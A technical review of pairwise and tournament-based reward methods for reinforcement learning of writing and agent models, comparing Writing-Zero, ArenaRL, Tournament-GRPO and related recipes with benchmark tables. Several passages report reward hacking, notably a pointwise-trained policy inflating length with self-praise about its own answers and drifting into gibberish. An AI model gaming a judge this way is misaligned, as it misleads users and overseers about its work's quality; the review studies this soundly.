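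If the judge guesses, so that every verdict against the pivot is a coin toss, only 2% of groups have at most 3 or at least 13 wins. The filter therefore keeps nearly all groups with random verdicts but discards almost half of those with perfectly consistent verdicts. Requiring two votes reduces this problem, because a guessing judge then gives each sample only a 25% chance of +1, and 46% of groups have too few wins to pass.

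### Better on one test, worse on another

Jia and colleagues compared their method with GRPO runs that used the in-house pointwise reward model. They scored the resulting policies on WritingBench, here on a 10-point scale, and on their own Writing Testset of 211 user requests.

| Training | WritingBench | Writing Testset |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base, no further training | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Same model, pointwise reward and GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 |
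| Same model, pairwise judge and BRPO (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned in-house model | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Same model, pointwise reward and GRPO | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Same model, pairwise judge and BRPO (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 |

Writing-Zero leads the pointwise run by 1.01 points on the Writing Testset and trails it by 0.58 on WritingBench. Jia and colleagues attribute the pointwise run's high WritingBench score to reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score without doing the task well. Some responses turned into largely unreadable gibberish early in that run, which is good evidence against its WritingBench score. But the benchmarks also disagree about the two policies that started from the fine-tuned model, and the team reports no such collapse there.

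The Writing Testset has a weakness too, because its scores come from a reward model trained on human preferences between earlier responses to the same 211 requests. The team reports that these scores agree closely with human judgments but does not give a figure.

Text length provides more direct evidence of reward hacking. Responses averaged 1,872 in length in the pointwise run and 1,292 in Writing-Zero. About 60% of the difference comes from passages in which the model explains why its response is good, which averaged 417 in the pointwise run and 58 in Writing-Zero.

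Human evaluators compared the policies trained from the fine-tuned model on 166 requests. They preferred Writing-R1 to its starting model on 47, preferred the starting model on 13 and saw no difference on 106. Writing-R1 won 28, lost 18 and tied 120 against the policy trained with pointwise rewards. The first result is clear, but the second could easily be chance, because a split at least as uneven as 28 to 18 would occur about 18% of the time if the evaluators had no real preference.

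These experiments cannot show how much the pivot contributed, because the judge and the algorithm changed together. The pointwise runs used GRPO's normalisation and a different kind of reward model, trained on different data. Two further runs could have separated the effects. One would apply BRPO's rule to the pointwise scores, giving +1 to each sample that scores above the pivot. The other would keep the pairwise judge and replace the pivot with a stored text.

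The shorter responses are probably due more to the judge than to the pivot. GRPO also rewards a sample only for doing better than the rest of its group, so either algorithm rewards added self-praise if it raises the judge's scores and some samples have more of it than others. The pairwise judge was less accurate on the test pairs than the pointwise model, but it may still have been less likely to reward this kind of padding.

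### Later recipes with opponents from the group

Later recipes also choose opponents from within the group. *Open Rubric System*, by many of the same researchers, keeps the random pivot. *UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives each sample its own random opponent. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) compares every sample with every other.

| Recipe | Opponent | Comparisons for n samples | Reward for quality |
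|---|---|---|---|
| Writing-Zero | One pivot | n − 1 per vote | +1 or −1 |
| Open Rubric System | One pivot | 2(n − 1), with both orders | Weighted score from −2 to 2 |
| UniCreative | One for each sample | n | +2 or −2 |
| Rubric Curriculum RL | All other samples | n(n − 1)/2 per criterion | Share of wins |

None of the experiments reported for these recipes changes only the opponent, so the results support each recipe as a whole and, in two cases, the use of comparisons instead of pointwise scores.

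### Open Rubric System: new criteria for every pair

In *Open Rubric System*, Jia and colleagues use Qwen3-235B as the judge, with no special training. For each sample, the judge first lists how the text differs from the pivot and then writes weighted criteria that address those differences. It scores the sample against the pivot from −2 to 2 on each criterion, and a program computes the weighted average. If a program can check a requirement, such as a word limit, meeting it raises the reward and missing it lowers the reward.

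The judge gives better verdicts when it writes the criteria after reading both texts. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preference judgments, the full method scored 90.7, while a version in which the judge wrote the criteria from the request alone scored 86.2. In training, however, such specific criteria make samples harder to rank. The judge may compare one sample with the pivot on tone and another with the same pivot on structure, so scores of 0.8 and 0.5 do not necessarily mean that the first sample is better.

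The judge compares each pair in both orders and records "Same" if the verdicts contradict each other. During training, the share of such pairs rose from about 30% to 45% by step 70 and then levelled off. On benchmarks, where the two texts usually come from different models, the same judge recorded "Same" for 6% to 21% of pairs. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to the similarity of texts from a single policy. Under Writing-Zero's rule, 45% ties would lower the average advantage to −0.45. A graded score avoids this because it can treat a tie as neutral, but the policy still learns no preference from nearly half of the comparisons.

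They trained the same policy with three rewards. Its average score over five benchmarks was 68.4 with a pointwise reward model, 69.4 when the rubric judge graded each text alone, and 71.3 with the full pairwise method. The last two runs used the same judge and general principles, so this test comes closer than Writing-Zero to isolating the value of comparison. Most of the overall gain came from two benchmarks, JudgeMark-v2 and IFScale, and the score on EQ-Bench fell from 82.2 to 81.2. The effect of the pivot itself remains unknown because the test included no other kind of reference.

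Even with a single pivot, judging was the slowest part of training. Each step took about 48 minutes, with 45% of that time spent on judging and 33% on generating the samples, although the judge ran on 128 dedicated GPUs. Comparing all pairs in a group of 16 would multiply the number of judgments by eight.

### UniCreative: a separate opponent for each sample

Wei and colleagues train policies to write both long stories and short pieces such as greetings. Their judge is a small model fine-tuned on about 49,000 preferences between texts, half of them shown in swapped order to reduce position bias. It writes criteria for the request and then picks a winner. For each of the six samples in a group, the trainer draws an opponent at random from the other five.

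With separate opponents, one unusually strong or weak text cannot decide every comparison in the group. If the judge always prefers the better text, the best sample always wins and the worst always loses, so the quality rewards are never all equal. The sample ranked i-th wins with probability (6 − i)/5, which equals its win rate in an all-pairs comparison.

The weakness of drawing a separate opponent for each sample is that a worse sample can get a higher reward than a better one. In a group of six, the second-best sample loses if it draws the best, while the third-best wins if it draws any of the three below it. If the draws are independent, the third-best sample gets the higher reward 12% of the time, and the second-best gets it 32% of the time. A shared pivot leaves more samples tied, but with a consistent judge it never gives a worse sample the higher reward. Even if the better sample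 is the pivot, the worse one loses to it and both receive −1.

Other parts of the reward can outweigh the comparison. Long pieces must begin with a plan and short ones must not, and a text that breaks this rule loses 5 points. A winning text with the wrong structure therefore gets 2 − 5 = −3, less than the −2 given to a losing text with the right structure. A text of unsuitable length can lose up to 5 points more. The trainer applies GRPO's normalisation after adding these penalties, so a single violation in a group shrinks the difference between the normalised rewards of the other winners and losers.

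Training raised the WritingBench score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 77.11 to 82.42 on a 100-point scale. On a test of short greetings, the share of texts rated excellent rose from 68.0% to 93.6%. Wei and colleagues compare their trained models with the starting models and with other language models. They do not vary the reference text or remove the comparison from the reward, so the gains could come from any part of the training method.

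### Rubric Curriculum RL: all pairs, one criterion at a time

Motwani and colleagues (ICML 2026) use a frozen copy of the starting policy as the judge, which is Qwen3-4B in their main experiments. The judge compares every pair in a group of eight stories on one criterion at a time. Training starts with how well each story follows the prompt and adds a new criterion every 100 steps until there are 13, with the newest always carrying half the weight. A story's reward is the weighted average of its win rates. The trainer subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

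They also derive the conditions under which such a reward improves the policy. Let μ be the average difference in true quality between two samples, and let ν be the judge's chance of picking the better one, minus one half, with larger differences counting for more. For a small update of strength β, the expected improvement is approximately

(β/2) × μ × ν.

If two samples differ by 0.10 on average on a scale from 0 to 1 and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, μ × ν is 0.02. Progress stops when the samples become equally good or the judge can no longer tell them apart. Quality falls if the policy finds texts that make the judge prefer the worse sample. The rising share of "Same" verdicts in *Open Rubric System* suggests that μ, ν or both had shrunk. The derivation assumes that the order of the texts does not affect the verdict. Without the filter, the derivation also applies to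 a random pivot, whose average reward follows the same win rate.

One set of experiments separates the effect of comparing texts from that of adding criteria gradually. The figures show how often each trained policy beat its starting model on FictionBench, a short-story test judged by GPT-5.2.

| Reward | All criteria from the start | Criteria added gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scores | 57.5% | 55.7% |
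| All-pairs comparison | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Comparison added 12 points when all the criteria applied from the start and 18 points when they were introduced gradually. The gradual schedule added about 4 points with comparison and slightly lowered scores without it. Introducing the criteria in three random orders gave results between 73.9% and 81.0%, a spread of about 7 points, which is larger than the schedule's effect but smaller than comparison's. On a second writing benchmark, comparison added 7 to 8 points, but results for the random orders ranged from 51.4% to 72.1%, so comparison's advantage is much less certain there.

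On HealthBench, which tests answers to health questions, pairwise comparison made little difference. The full method improved the score by 14.6%, compared with 13.4% for pointwise scores with the same schedule. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can grade a single answer reliably when the criterion is easy to check, such as whether it lists a treatment's side effects. Judging whether a story has a convincing plot is harder without another story to compare it with.

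According to the ICML abstract of *Rubric Curriculum RL*, baselines plateau or collapse within a few hundred steps, while the new method keeps improving past 1,000. Over five runs, its win rate on FictionBench reached about 75% by step 1,300, while the pointwise baseline levelled off between 55% and 65%. None of the nine learning rates the team tried for the baseline brought its win rate close to the new method's. Three professional annotators preferred the new policy's stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time, but they did not compare them with the baseline's stories.

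The long period of improvement may not be due to comparison alone, because the baseline also lacked the gradual schedule. Motwani and colleagues also tracked entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's word choices are. With the full method, it ended at 93% of its initial value. When they kept the comparisons but applied all the criteria from the start, it fell to 83% within 300 steps. The schedule therefore seems important for keeping the samples different enough to compare.

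Another experiment supports the same conclusion. When the team trained policies on a single criterion for 200 steps, the policies' stories kept improving on that criterion, but overall quality peaked around step 100 and then declined. Rivals from the same policy become harder to beat as the policy improves, but comparing stories against them does not correct for a criterion that covers only part of what makes a story good.

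With eight samples and all 13 criteria active, each prompt requires 364 comparisons if the judge sees each pair once. Comparing the samples only with a pivot would require 91. Motwani and colleagues consider the amount of computation in their own setup manageable but expect larger groups to require a tournament, which could recover the ranking with a number of comparisons that grows roughly as n log n instead of n².

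## ArenaRL: five tournament formats tested on the same task

Zhang and colleagues, at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab and its map service Amap, presented ArenaRL at ICML 2026. They train agents that search, call tools and then write a travel plan or a research report. Unlike the recipes above, ArenaRL came with a controlled experiment, in which they trained the same model with each of five ways of ranking a group of runs and varied nothing else.

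### Judge noise and real differences

ArenaRL is a response to discriminative collapse, in which pointwise scores bunch together as a policy improves. Zhang and colleagues measured it on one example request. The judge scored each run in a group once, and the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it scored the same runs repeatedly, the scores for a single run varied by about 0.02.

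The spread of 0.03 includes noise because the judge scored each run only once. If the noise does not depend on quality, the real spread is √(0.03² − 0.02²), or about 0.022, so the noise is about as large as the real differences.

If quality and noise both follow a normal distribution, single scores still put two runs in the right order about 77% of the time. But runs become more alike as the policy improves. If the real spread halves, the figure falls to 66%, yet the advantages stay as large as before because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. These numbers come from one request, so they may not be typical. Repeated scoring also reveals only random noise. A judge that always favours long answers gives consistent scores, so its bias looks like a real difference.

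Scoring each run several times and averaging the results is a simpler way to reduce random noise than running a tournament. Four scores per run would halve the noise and raise the 77% to 87%. For a group of 16, that takes 64 judge calls, while ArenaRL's preferred tournament takes 60 if judging a pair in both orders takes two calls. Zhang and colleagues did not test repeated scoring.

### What the judge reads

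The training judge, Qwen3-Max, reads the request and two complete runs, including the reasoning, the tool calls and the final answer. It scores each run from 0 to 10 on three criteria for the process and four for the answer. It averages each set of scores, rounds both averages to whole numbers and combines them. The process counts for 60% of the total for travel plans, 50% for research reports and 40% for creative and professional writing, where the process is the model's reasoning before the text.

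Zhang and colleagues say that the judge examines the logic of the reasoning. But for travel plans, its instructions are to score the process only on the actual tool calls. On that task, better reasoning helps only if it leads to better calls or a better answer.

The judge compares each pair in both orders, and the trainer adds up each run's two scores. If the judge gives half a point extra to whichever run comes first, each run receives the bonus once, so it cancels out. When the two verdicts contradict each other, the run with the larger winning margin wins the match. For example, a run that wins by 1.0 in one order and loses by 0.4 in the other wins, whereas *Open Rubric System* would record the pair as "Same".

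The rounding works against the method's purpose. On the ten-point scale, the total from one reading can only move in steps of 0.5 for a research report and 0.2 for a travel plan, so two strong runs can easily tie even when the judge gave them different marks on individual criteria.

### Five ways to rank eight runs

| Format | Comparisons for eight runs | What decides the rank |
|---|---|---|
| Refreshed anchor | 7 | Score received next to the anchor |
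| Swiss system | 12 | Wins, then the opponents' wins |
| Double elimination | 14 | Survival until the second loss, then scores |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | Survival until the first loss, then scores |
| Round robin | 28 | Share of wins |

These numbers count each pair once.

With the **refreshed anchor**, the judge compares each of seven sampled runs with an anchor written by the current policy. A run's rank depends on its own score in that comparison, and the anchor's rank depends on its average score over all seven. The anchor's score in a single comparison doesn't affect its opponent's rank, so a run that gets 8 while the anchor gets 7.5 ranks above a run that gets 7.5 while the anchor gets 6. This is closer to grading with a reference in view than to counting wins. It also separates the runs into up to eight levels, compared with two for a win-or-lose reward.

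In the **Swiss system**, each run plays three rounds against opponents with the same record so far. Zhang and colleagues list the number of matches as N log N, which would be 24 for eight runs, but the rounds they describe contain 12. If the judge makes no mistakes, one run wins all three matches, three runs win two, three win one, and one wins none. The number of wins by each run's opponents breaks the ties.

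**Double elimination** removes a run after its second loss, so one unlucky verdict does not end its tournament. The first pairings are random.

**Seeded single elimination** is the format that ArenaRL adopts. It spends its first seven comparisons on a preliminary ranking.

1. The judge compares seven runs with the refreshed anchor, and the scores order all eight as seeds.
2. In the first round, seed 1 plays seed 8, seed 2 plays seed 7, and so on.
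3. The winners go on to two semi-finals and a final, which makes seven matches in all.
4. A run that survives longer ranks higher. Among runs that lose in the same round, the one with the higher total score so far ranks higher.

The seeding keeps strong runs from knocking each other out early. With random pairings, the second-best of eight runs has a 1 in 7 chance of meeting the best in the first round. It would then rank fifth at best and receive a reward of at most 0.43, instead of the 0.86 for second place.

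Half the runs in a group lose in the first round, so only the tie-break determines the order of the bottom half. Each of these runs has one score from the seeding and one from its only match, against different opponents. ArenaRL therefore still relies on graded scores for half of its ranking, although the judge scores each run alongside another.

In the published pseudocode, the run listed second advances when a match is drawn, and in the first round that is the lower seed. This is probably an oversight, since advancing the higher seed would make better use of the preliminary ranking.

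**Round robin** is the all-pairs comparison. Zhang and colleagues treat it as the standard that the cheaper formats should approach.

### Ranks always spread the rewards

All five formats produce a ranking from 0 for the best run to N − 1 for the worst, and the same formula turns it into rewards:

r = 1 − rank / (N − 1)

GRPO then normalises the rewards to get the advantages. In a group of eight, these are always 1.53, 1.09, 0.65 and 0.22 for the top half and the negatives of those values for the bottom half.

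The advantages can never all be zero, so this reward cannot saturate the way a win-or-lose comparison with a fixed anchor can. But eight equally good runs still receive full-size advantages. Declaring ties would prevent this if the reward were the win rate, but it does not help here because the trainer gives runs separate ranks even when their win rates are equal.

Zhang and colleagues criticise GRPO for enlarging noise when the scores in a group are close together, but ranking does this too. Ranking limits the effect of uneven gaps, such as when three runs score 0.9 and one scores 0.8, but it cannot make the order more accurate. Any improvement in accuracy must come from judging the runs side by side. The trainer could also skip groups in which most verdicts change when the two runs are shown in the opposite order, but ArenaRL doesn't do this.

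### The test on travel plans

The formats compete on Open-Travel, a benchmark that the team built from real requests to Amap. Its 250 test requests are in Chinese, with 50 for each of five tasks:

- Direction: a route through several stops
- Search: places near a given location
- Compare: a choice between means of transport
- 1-Day: a day's itinerary in one city
- M-Day: a trip of several days, which the imitation training did not cover

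The policy is Qwen3-8B-Base after imitation training on 2,600 examples. It can look up places, plan routes and search for general travel information. A language model simulates the flight and train listings. Two judges, Qwen3-Max and Claude Sonnet 4, compare a trained policy's runs with stored runs from strong commercial models, and the policy's score is its share of wins, excluding ties. The benchmark thus uses a fixed reference for testing, though none of the five formats uses one for training.

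Each training step used eight requests with eight runs each. Zhang and colleagues report these win rates, in percent:

| Format | Mean | Search | Direction | 1-Day | Compare | M-Day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 16.4 | 29.7 | 10.6 | 20.4 | 14.1 | 7.1 |
| Refreshed anchor | 27.8 | 41.3 | 18.0 | 31.1 | 30.9 | 17.6 |
| Swiss system | 28.3 | 43.0 | 20.9 | 38.6 | 27.9 | 11.1 |
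| Double elimination | 30.2 | 52.4 | 12.6 | 39.9 | 33.7 | 12.3 |
| Seeded single elimination | 32.5 | 69.9 | 16.9 | 34.9 | 22.9 | 18.1 |
| Round robin | 32.9 | 66.3 | 23.3 | 32.1 | 23.6 | 19.0 |

Seeded single elimination has nearly the same mean score as round robin but needs half as many comparisons. It takes seven more comparisons than the anchor alone and scores 4.7 points higher. Round robin takes another 14 comparisons and adds only 0.4 points.

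However, this order comes almost entirely from Search. Without that task, the five means are 24.4 for the anchor, 24.6 for both the Swiss system and double elimination, 23.2 for the seeded tournament and 24.5 for round robin. The refreshed anchor beats round robin by 7.3 points on Compare, and double elimination has the best result on both Compare and 1-Day.

A mean over 250 requests has a standard error of about 3 points, and the standard error of the difference between two formats is about 4. The full range of 5.1 points is therefore only slightly larger than chance would often produce. The gap of 28.6 points on Search is about three standard errors, so it probably reflects a real difference between the trained models. It is less clear whether the format caused it, because Zhang and colleagues report one result per format and a second training run could turn out differently.

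ArenaRL also reports that the seeded tournament beats round robin by 3.6 points on Search and 2.8 on 1-Day, and suggests that seeding filters out noise. These leads are too small to support this explanation, since each comes from only 50 requests. The test also lacks a single-elimination tournament without seeding. Double elimination has random first pairings, but it also gives second chances, so comparing it with the seeded format does not isolate the effect of seeding.

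The evidence for gains over the starting policy is much stronger. Even the weakest format adds 11.4 points, about three standard errors. For this task, comparing samples within the group appears to matter more than the choice of tournament format.

The current policy rewrites the refreshed anchor at every step, so the result for this anchor does not show how well a stored reference would have done. The anchor also belongs to the group and receives its own advantage. A stored plan from a commercial model would have been much harder to beat at the start, when the policy won only 16.4% of its test comparisons with such plans. Tongyi Lab has released the test requests, the reinforcement learning prompts and the code for all five formats, so other researchers could add a stored reference to the comparison.

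### Travel plans, research reports and writing

Zhang and colleagues then compared the seeded tournament with GRPO and Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), both of which used pointwise scores. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that applies the clipping rule to a whole text instead of to each token. The comparison used Open-Travel, three public writing benchmarks, and Open-DeepResearch, the team's own set of 100 requests for reports and explanations that need web research.

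| Training | Travel win rate | Research win rate | Valid research answers | Writing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 16.4 | 16.7 | 32% | 72.17 |
| GRPO | 16.4 | 25.2 | 17% | 73.60 |
| GSPO | 17.2 | 25.2 | 21% | 73.03 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8 | 64.3 | 99% | 80.30 |

ArenaRL's win rate on travel rose from 32.5 in the format test to 41.8 because the groups had 16 runs instead of eight. With groups of two, it was 20.8. Zhang and colleagues explain the improvement by wider exploration, since a larger group is more likely to contain an excellent run. But each step still used eight requests, so groups of 16 also gave the policy twice as many runs to learn from. A test with 16 requests and eight runs each would have separated the two effects. With the extra runs, the score for 1-Day rose from 34.9 to 58.0, but the score for Search fell from 69.9 to 66.1.

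On research tasks, the win rates count only requests for which the agent produced a valid answer. Many runs filled the model's context window before the final answer, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mainly to the high token use of research tasks and the many long examples in the imitation data. GRPO's 25.2% is therefore based on about 17 answers, with a standard error of roughly 10 points. If every missing answer counts as a loss, GRPO wins about 4% of the time, the imitation-trained model 5% and ArenaRL 64%. By that measure, GRPO did not improve the agent, and much of ArenaRL's advantage comes from producing valid answers more often.

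Pointwise training made the agent finish less often, which is surprising because a missing answer should be the easiest fault for a judge to penalize. Zhang and colleagues suspect that pointwise scores encouraged superficial traits such as length. They do not explain how the trainer scored a run without an answer, which could matter just as much.

On writing tasks, ArenaRL beats GRPO by an average of 6.7 points. The gain is about 7 points on WritingBench, whose six categories make up most of that average, and close to zero on open-ended question answering, where GSPO scores slightly higher than ArenaRL. Zhang and colleagues suggest that question answering depends more on what the model already knows.

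The travel score is also higher than those of all four commercial models in the paper, of which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with 31.6. This comparison is weak evidence about current models, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.5 on research in a later test by the same group, above ArenaRL's 64.3.

### Comparing answers or judging the whole run

A second difference is that the pointwise baselines' judge read only the final answer, while ArenaRL's judge also read the process. The benchmarks score the process too, and three of the seven criteria for research concern the research plan, the use of tools and the coverage of the searches. A policy trained on such criteria has an advantage on these benchmarks whether or not its reward comes from comparisons.

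On research, ArenaRL also beats GRPO on the four answer criteria, by an average of 36.5 points, compared with 42.5 on the three process criteria. Judging the process could still have improved the answers indirectly, by leading the agent to better material.

A follow-up, *ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), provides better evidence. It adds two baselines whose judge compares runs but reads only the final answers. One follows Writing-Zero and uses a random member of the group as the reference. The other is Pref-GRPO, an all-pairs method from image generation. Both use the same policy model and judge as GRPO. The last row repeats ArenaRL's results from the original paper, where training also started from the imitation-trained model.

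| Method | Judge reads | Comparisons per group of 16 | Travel | Research | Valid research answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Answer | None | 16.4 | 25.2 | 17% |
| Writing-Zero | Answer | 15 | 25.8 | 40.1 | 88% |
| Pref-GRPO | Answer | 120 | 32.2 | 47.3 | 96% |
| ArenaRL | Whole run | 30 | 41.8 | 64.3 | 99% |

(ArenaRL's research result used groups of eight, which need 14 comparisons.)

Comparing answers alone raises the travel score by 9.4 or 15.8 points over GRPO. It also restores most of the valid research answers, so the agent can learn to finish even when the judge doesn't see the process. ArenaRL adds another 9.6 points on travel with a quarter of Pref-GRPO's comparisons. Much of this gain probably comes from judging the whole run, since there is no obvious reason for a sparse tournament to beat a complete one. On these figures, about three fifths of ArenaRL's lead over GRPO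 on travel comes from comparison, and the rest comes from judging the whole run and from other differences between ArenaRL and Pref-GRPO.

The same results allow a rough comparison between using one pivot and comparing all pairs. Comparing all pairs scores 6.4 points higher on travel and 7.2 higher on research, but takes eight times as many comparisons. Writing-Zero's reward is also coarser, with only two values, so the choice of opponents is not the only difference.

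The methods that train by comparison also scored higher on DeepResearch Bench, an outside benchmark. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, played no part in the training and compares the finished report with a reference report, without reading the process that produced it. GRPO scored 28.6, Pref-GRPO 34.1 and ArenaRL 37.6.

The follow-up also reports running times and judge calls for groups of 16 on travel. GRPO took 57 minutes and 128 calls, ArenaRL 76 minutes and 240 calls, and Pref-GRPO, which compares all pairs, 122 minutes and 960 calls. The call counts match a single training step with eight groups, counting each pair once. The original ArenaRL paper calls all-pairs comparison intractable for training with large groups. At this group size, it takes about 1.6 times as long as ArenaRL, which is slow but possible, at least when the judge reads only the answers.

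Qwen3-Max was both the training judge and one of the two test judges, so ArenaRL could have won merely by learning its preferences. Zhang and colleagues compared the test judges' verdicts with human evaluations, found 73.9% agreement, and concluded that this had not happened. But if the judges mostly disagreed with people by preferring ArenaRL's runs, the win rate would still be too high. Separate win rates for each test judge, or from the human evaluators, would test for this bias more directly. Amap's own tests offer some outside support, since its main business metric, which the paper does not define, rose from 69% to 80% on complex travel requests.

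### ArenaFlow: credit for individual steps

ArenaRL gives every step of a run the same advantage. If an agent makes one decisive search and nine routine ones, the update reinforces all ten equally. ArenaFlow, from September 2026, keeps the seeded tournament but also has the judge identify which steps helped the winner of each match.

A step counts for more if the judge names it in a later round, when the opponents are stronger. For each run, the trainer adds up these weights for every step and divides them by the largest total in that run. The result g lies between 0 and 1 and changes the step's advantage as follows:

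A(step) = A(run) + max(A(run), 0) × g

The most important step of a good run therefore gets about twice the run's advantage, and steps the judge never names keep the original value. Runs with a negative advantage stay unchanged. In a group of 16, these are the eight runs that lose in the first round.

For example, the winner among 16 runs has an advantage of 1.63. Suppose the judge names one step in all four rounds and another only in the final, and the weight increases moderately from round to round (η = 1 in the paper's formula). The first step then gets 3.25, the second about 2.20 and an unnamed step 1.63. Because of the division, the round weights affect only how steps within the same run compare. A run that won only one match also gets double the advantage on its named steps, even though the evidence for them comes from the weakest round.

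ArenaFlow also has a language model summarise what worked in the winning run as written advice, called a "skill". The trainer adds the three most suitable skills to the prompt for later requests. It drops a skill if the judge rates its contribution, over at least five uses, below that of the others.

Zhang and colleagues trained ArenaFlow without imitation training and retrained ArenaRL the same way for comparison. This gave ArenaRL a third travel score, 35.9. The retrained version scored lower on Search than the version that began with imitation (47.0 instead of 66.1) but much higher on M-Day (38.4 instead of 21.0), the task missing from the imitation data.

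ArenaFlow reached 55.4 on travel and 69.1 on research, where the retrained ArenaRL scored 54.7. Removing parts of the method lowered the travel score as follows:

| Version | Travel win rate |
|---|---|
| Full ArenaFlow | 55.4 |
| Same weight for every round | 51.1 |
| No evaluation or removal of skills | 50.7 |
| No extra credit for steps | 48.6 |
| No skills | 41.2 |
| ArenaRL | 35.9 |

The extra credit for steps adds 6.8 points with the skills. Without them, ArenaFlow still beats ArenaRL by 5.3 points, so the benefit is similar. The skills add more, 14.2 points, but partly by giving the agent better instructions. The benchmark prompt also includes the skills, so ArenaFlow is tested with instructions that ArenaRL is not given.

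The step credit depends on the judge identifying the right steps. Three human annotators marked the decisive steps in 200 comparisons, and the judge found about 77% of them. The annotators had marked about 82% of the steps that the judge named, so nearly one in five of the named steps got extra credit that the annotators would not have given.

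## Tournament-GRPO: repeated tournaments for research reports

ArenaRL uses seeding to keep strong runs from meeting too early. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead draw the pairings at random and repeat the whole tournament several times. They train an agent to search the web and write reports, and they test ten versions of the tournament against all-pairs comparison and five pointwise rewards.

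### From points to rewards

Tournament-GRPO adapts a method for ranking search results. *TourRank* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to pick the most relevant documents from small sets. The chosen documents go on to the next round, and each document earns a point for every round it survives. Tournament-GRPO replaces the documents with reports and takes a prompt through these steps.

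1. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, researches and answers the prompt eight times, using a search tool and a page reader.
2. The trainer shuffles the eight samples and splits them into sets of two or sets of four.
3. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reads the prompt, the reports in one set, and five to seven criteria that GPT-4o wrote for this prompt before training. It names one winner from a set of two, or two winners from a set of four. It gives no reasons and cannot declare a tie.
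4. Each winner gets one point. The trainer shuffles the winners and splits them again, until one sample remains (with sets of two) or two remain (with sets of four).
5. The trainer repeats the tournament M times, always starting with all eight samples, and adds up the points.
6. It rescales the totals so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A sample in the required format gets another 1.

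With sets of two, a tournament has seven matches, with four in the first round, two in the second and one in the final. The four samples that lose in the first round get no points, the two that lose in the second get one point each, the losing finalist gets two and the winner gets three. If all eight samples have the right format, GRPO turns these points into the following advantages.

| Samples | Points | Rescaled reward | Advantage |
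|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.83 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2.02 |

GRPO would compute the same advantages from the raw points, so the rescaling only affects the weight of the format reward, which it makes equal to that of the whole tournament. A sample that wins the tournament in the wrong format gets 1, the same as a correctly formatted sample that loses in the first round.

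A single tournament leaves many samples tied. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures reward resolution by the share of pairs in a group that have identical rewards. Here the four first-round losers form six tied pairs and the two samples with one point form another, so 7 of the 28 pairs, or 25%, are tied. A win-or-lose comparison with a fixed anchor would leave at least 12 of the 28 pairs tied, and more if the wins and losses were uneven.

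### What the repeats add

Two tournaments allow totals from 0 to 6 and three allow totals from 0 to 9, so fewer samples tie. Repeating the tournament also reduces the effect of luck in the draw. The second-best sample has a 1 in 7 chance of meeting the best in the first round and scoring nothing, but only a 1 in 343 chance of this happening in all three tournaments.

The judge runs at temperature 0, so it always picks its most likely answer and should give the same verdict whenever it sees the same two reports in the same order. New information can come only from new pairings or from reversing the order of a pair.

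No matter how many times the trainer repeats the tournament, the points do not approach the all-pairs win rate. For an error-free judge, we can calculate each sample's average points over all possible draws and convert them into advantages.

| True rank | Sets of two | Sets of four | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.32 | 1.62 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 1.62 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| 4 | −0.21 | −0.16 | 0.22 |
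| 5 | −0.46 | −0.49 | −0.22 |
| 6 | −0.64 | −0.78 | −0.65 |
| 7 | −0.80 | −0.97 | −1.09 |
| 8 | −0.96 | −0.97 | −1.53 |

Tournaments with sets of two give the best sample most of the encouragement. Tournaments with sets of four always give the two best samples the same points, because both advance from any set they are in. The two worst samples also always get the same points as each other. ArenaRL's seeded elimination instead converts the final ranks into evenly spaced rewards.

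One logged example shows how unstable a single tournament can be. At training step 451, with M = 2 and sets of two, the task was to write a research methodology on poor sanitation in low-cost housing in South Africa. One report got three points and the full reward of 1. Another, which included the garbled heading "Queenship and Reliability", got no points. The full reward means that no sample had more than three points after two tournaments, although winning a single tournament earns three. If the log adds up points as the algorithm does, the winner of each tournament must have lost in the first round of the other.

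### Results after one and two epochs

Yang and colleagues test the trained agents on *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which scores each report against a stored reference using the same ratio that *QUEST* uses for its reward. A score of 50 out of 100 therefore means that the report and the reference are rated equal. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research wrote the references in or before April 2025.

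The original judge is Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Yang and colleagues use Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which also supplied the training rewards, so their scores can't be compared with published ones, such as the 46.98 that Du and colleagues report for OpenAI's Deep Research.

| Reward | After epoch one | After epoch two |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.13 | |
| One overall grade, GRPO | 38.60 | 32.14 |
| One overall grade, Dr. GRPO | 35.95 | 37.38 |
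| A grade per criterion, GRPO | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| A grade per criterion, Dr. GRPO | 36.97 | 37.51 |
| A grade per criterion, GDPO | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| All pairs | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Best of ten tournament settings | 52.28 | 55.09 |

(Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.)

The abstract of *Tournament-GRPO* reports a lead of 4.52 points over the strongest baseline, which is the difference between its score of 55.09 and the 50.57 for comparing all pairs. But GDPO, a pointwise method, scored slightly higher than all pairs, so the lead over the strongest baseline is 4.38 points. The correction is small, but it means that a pointwise method did about as well as exhaustive comparison.

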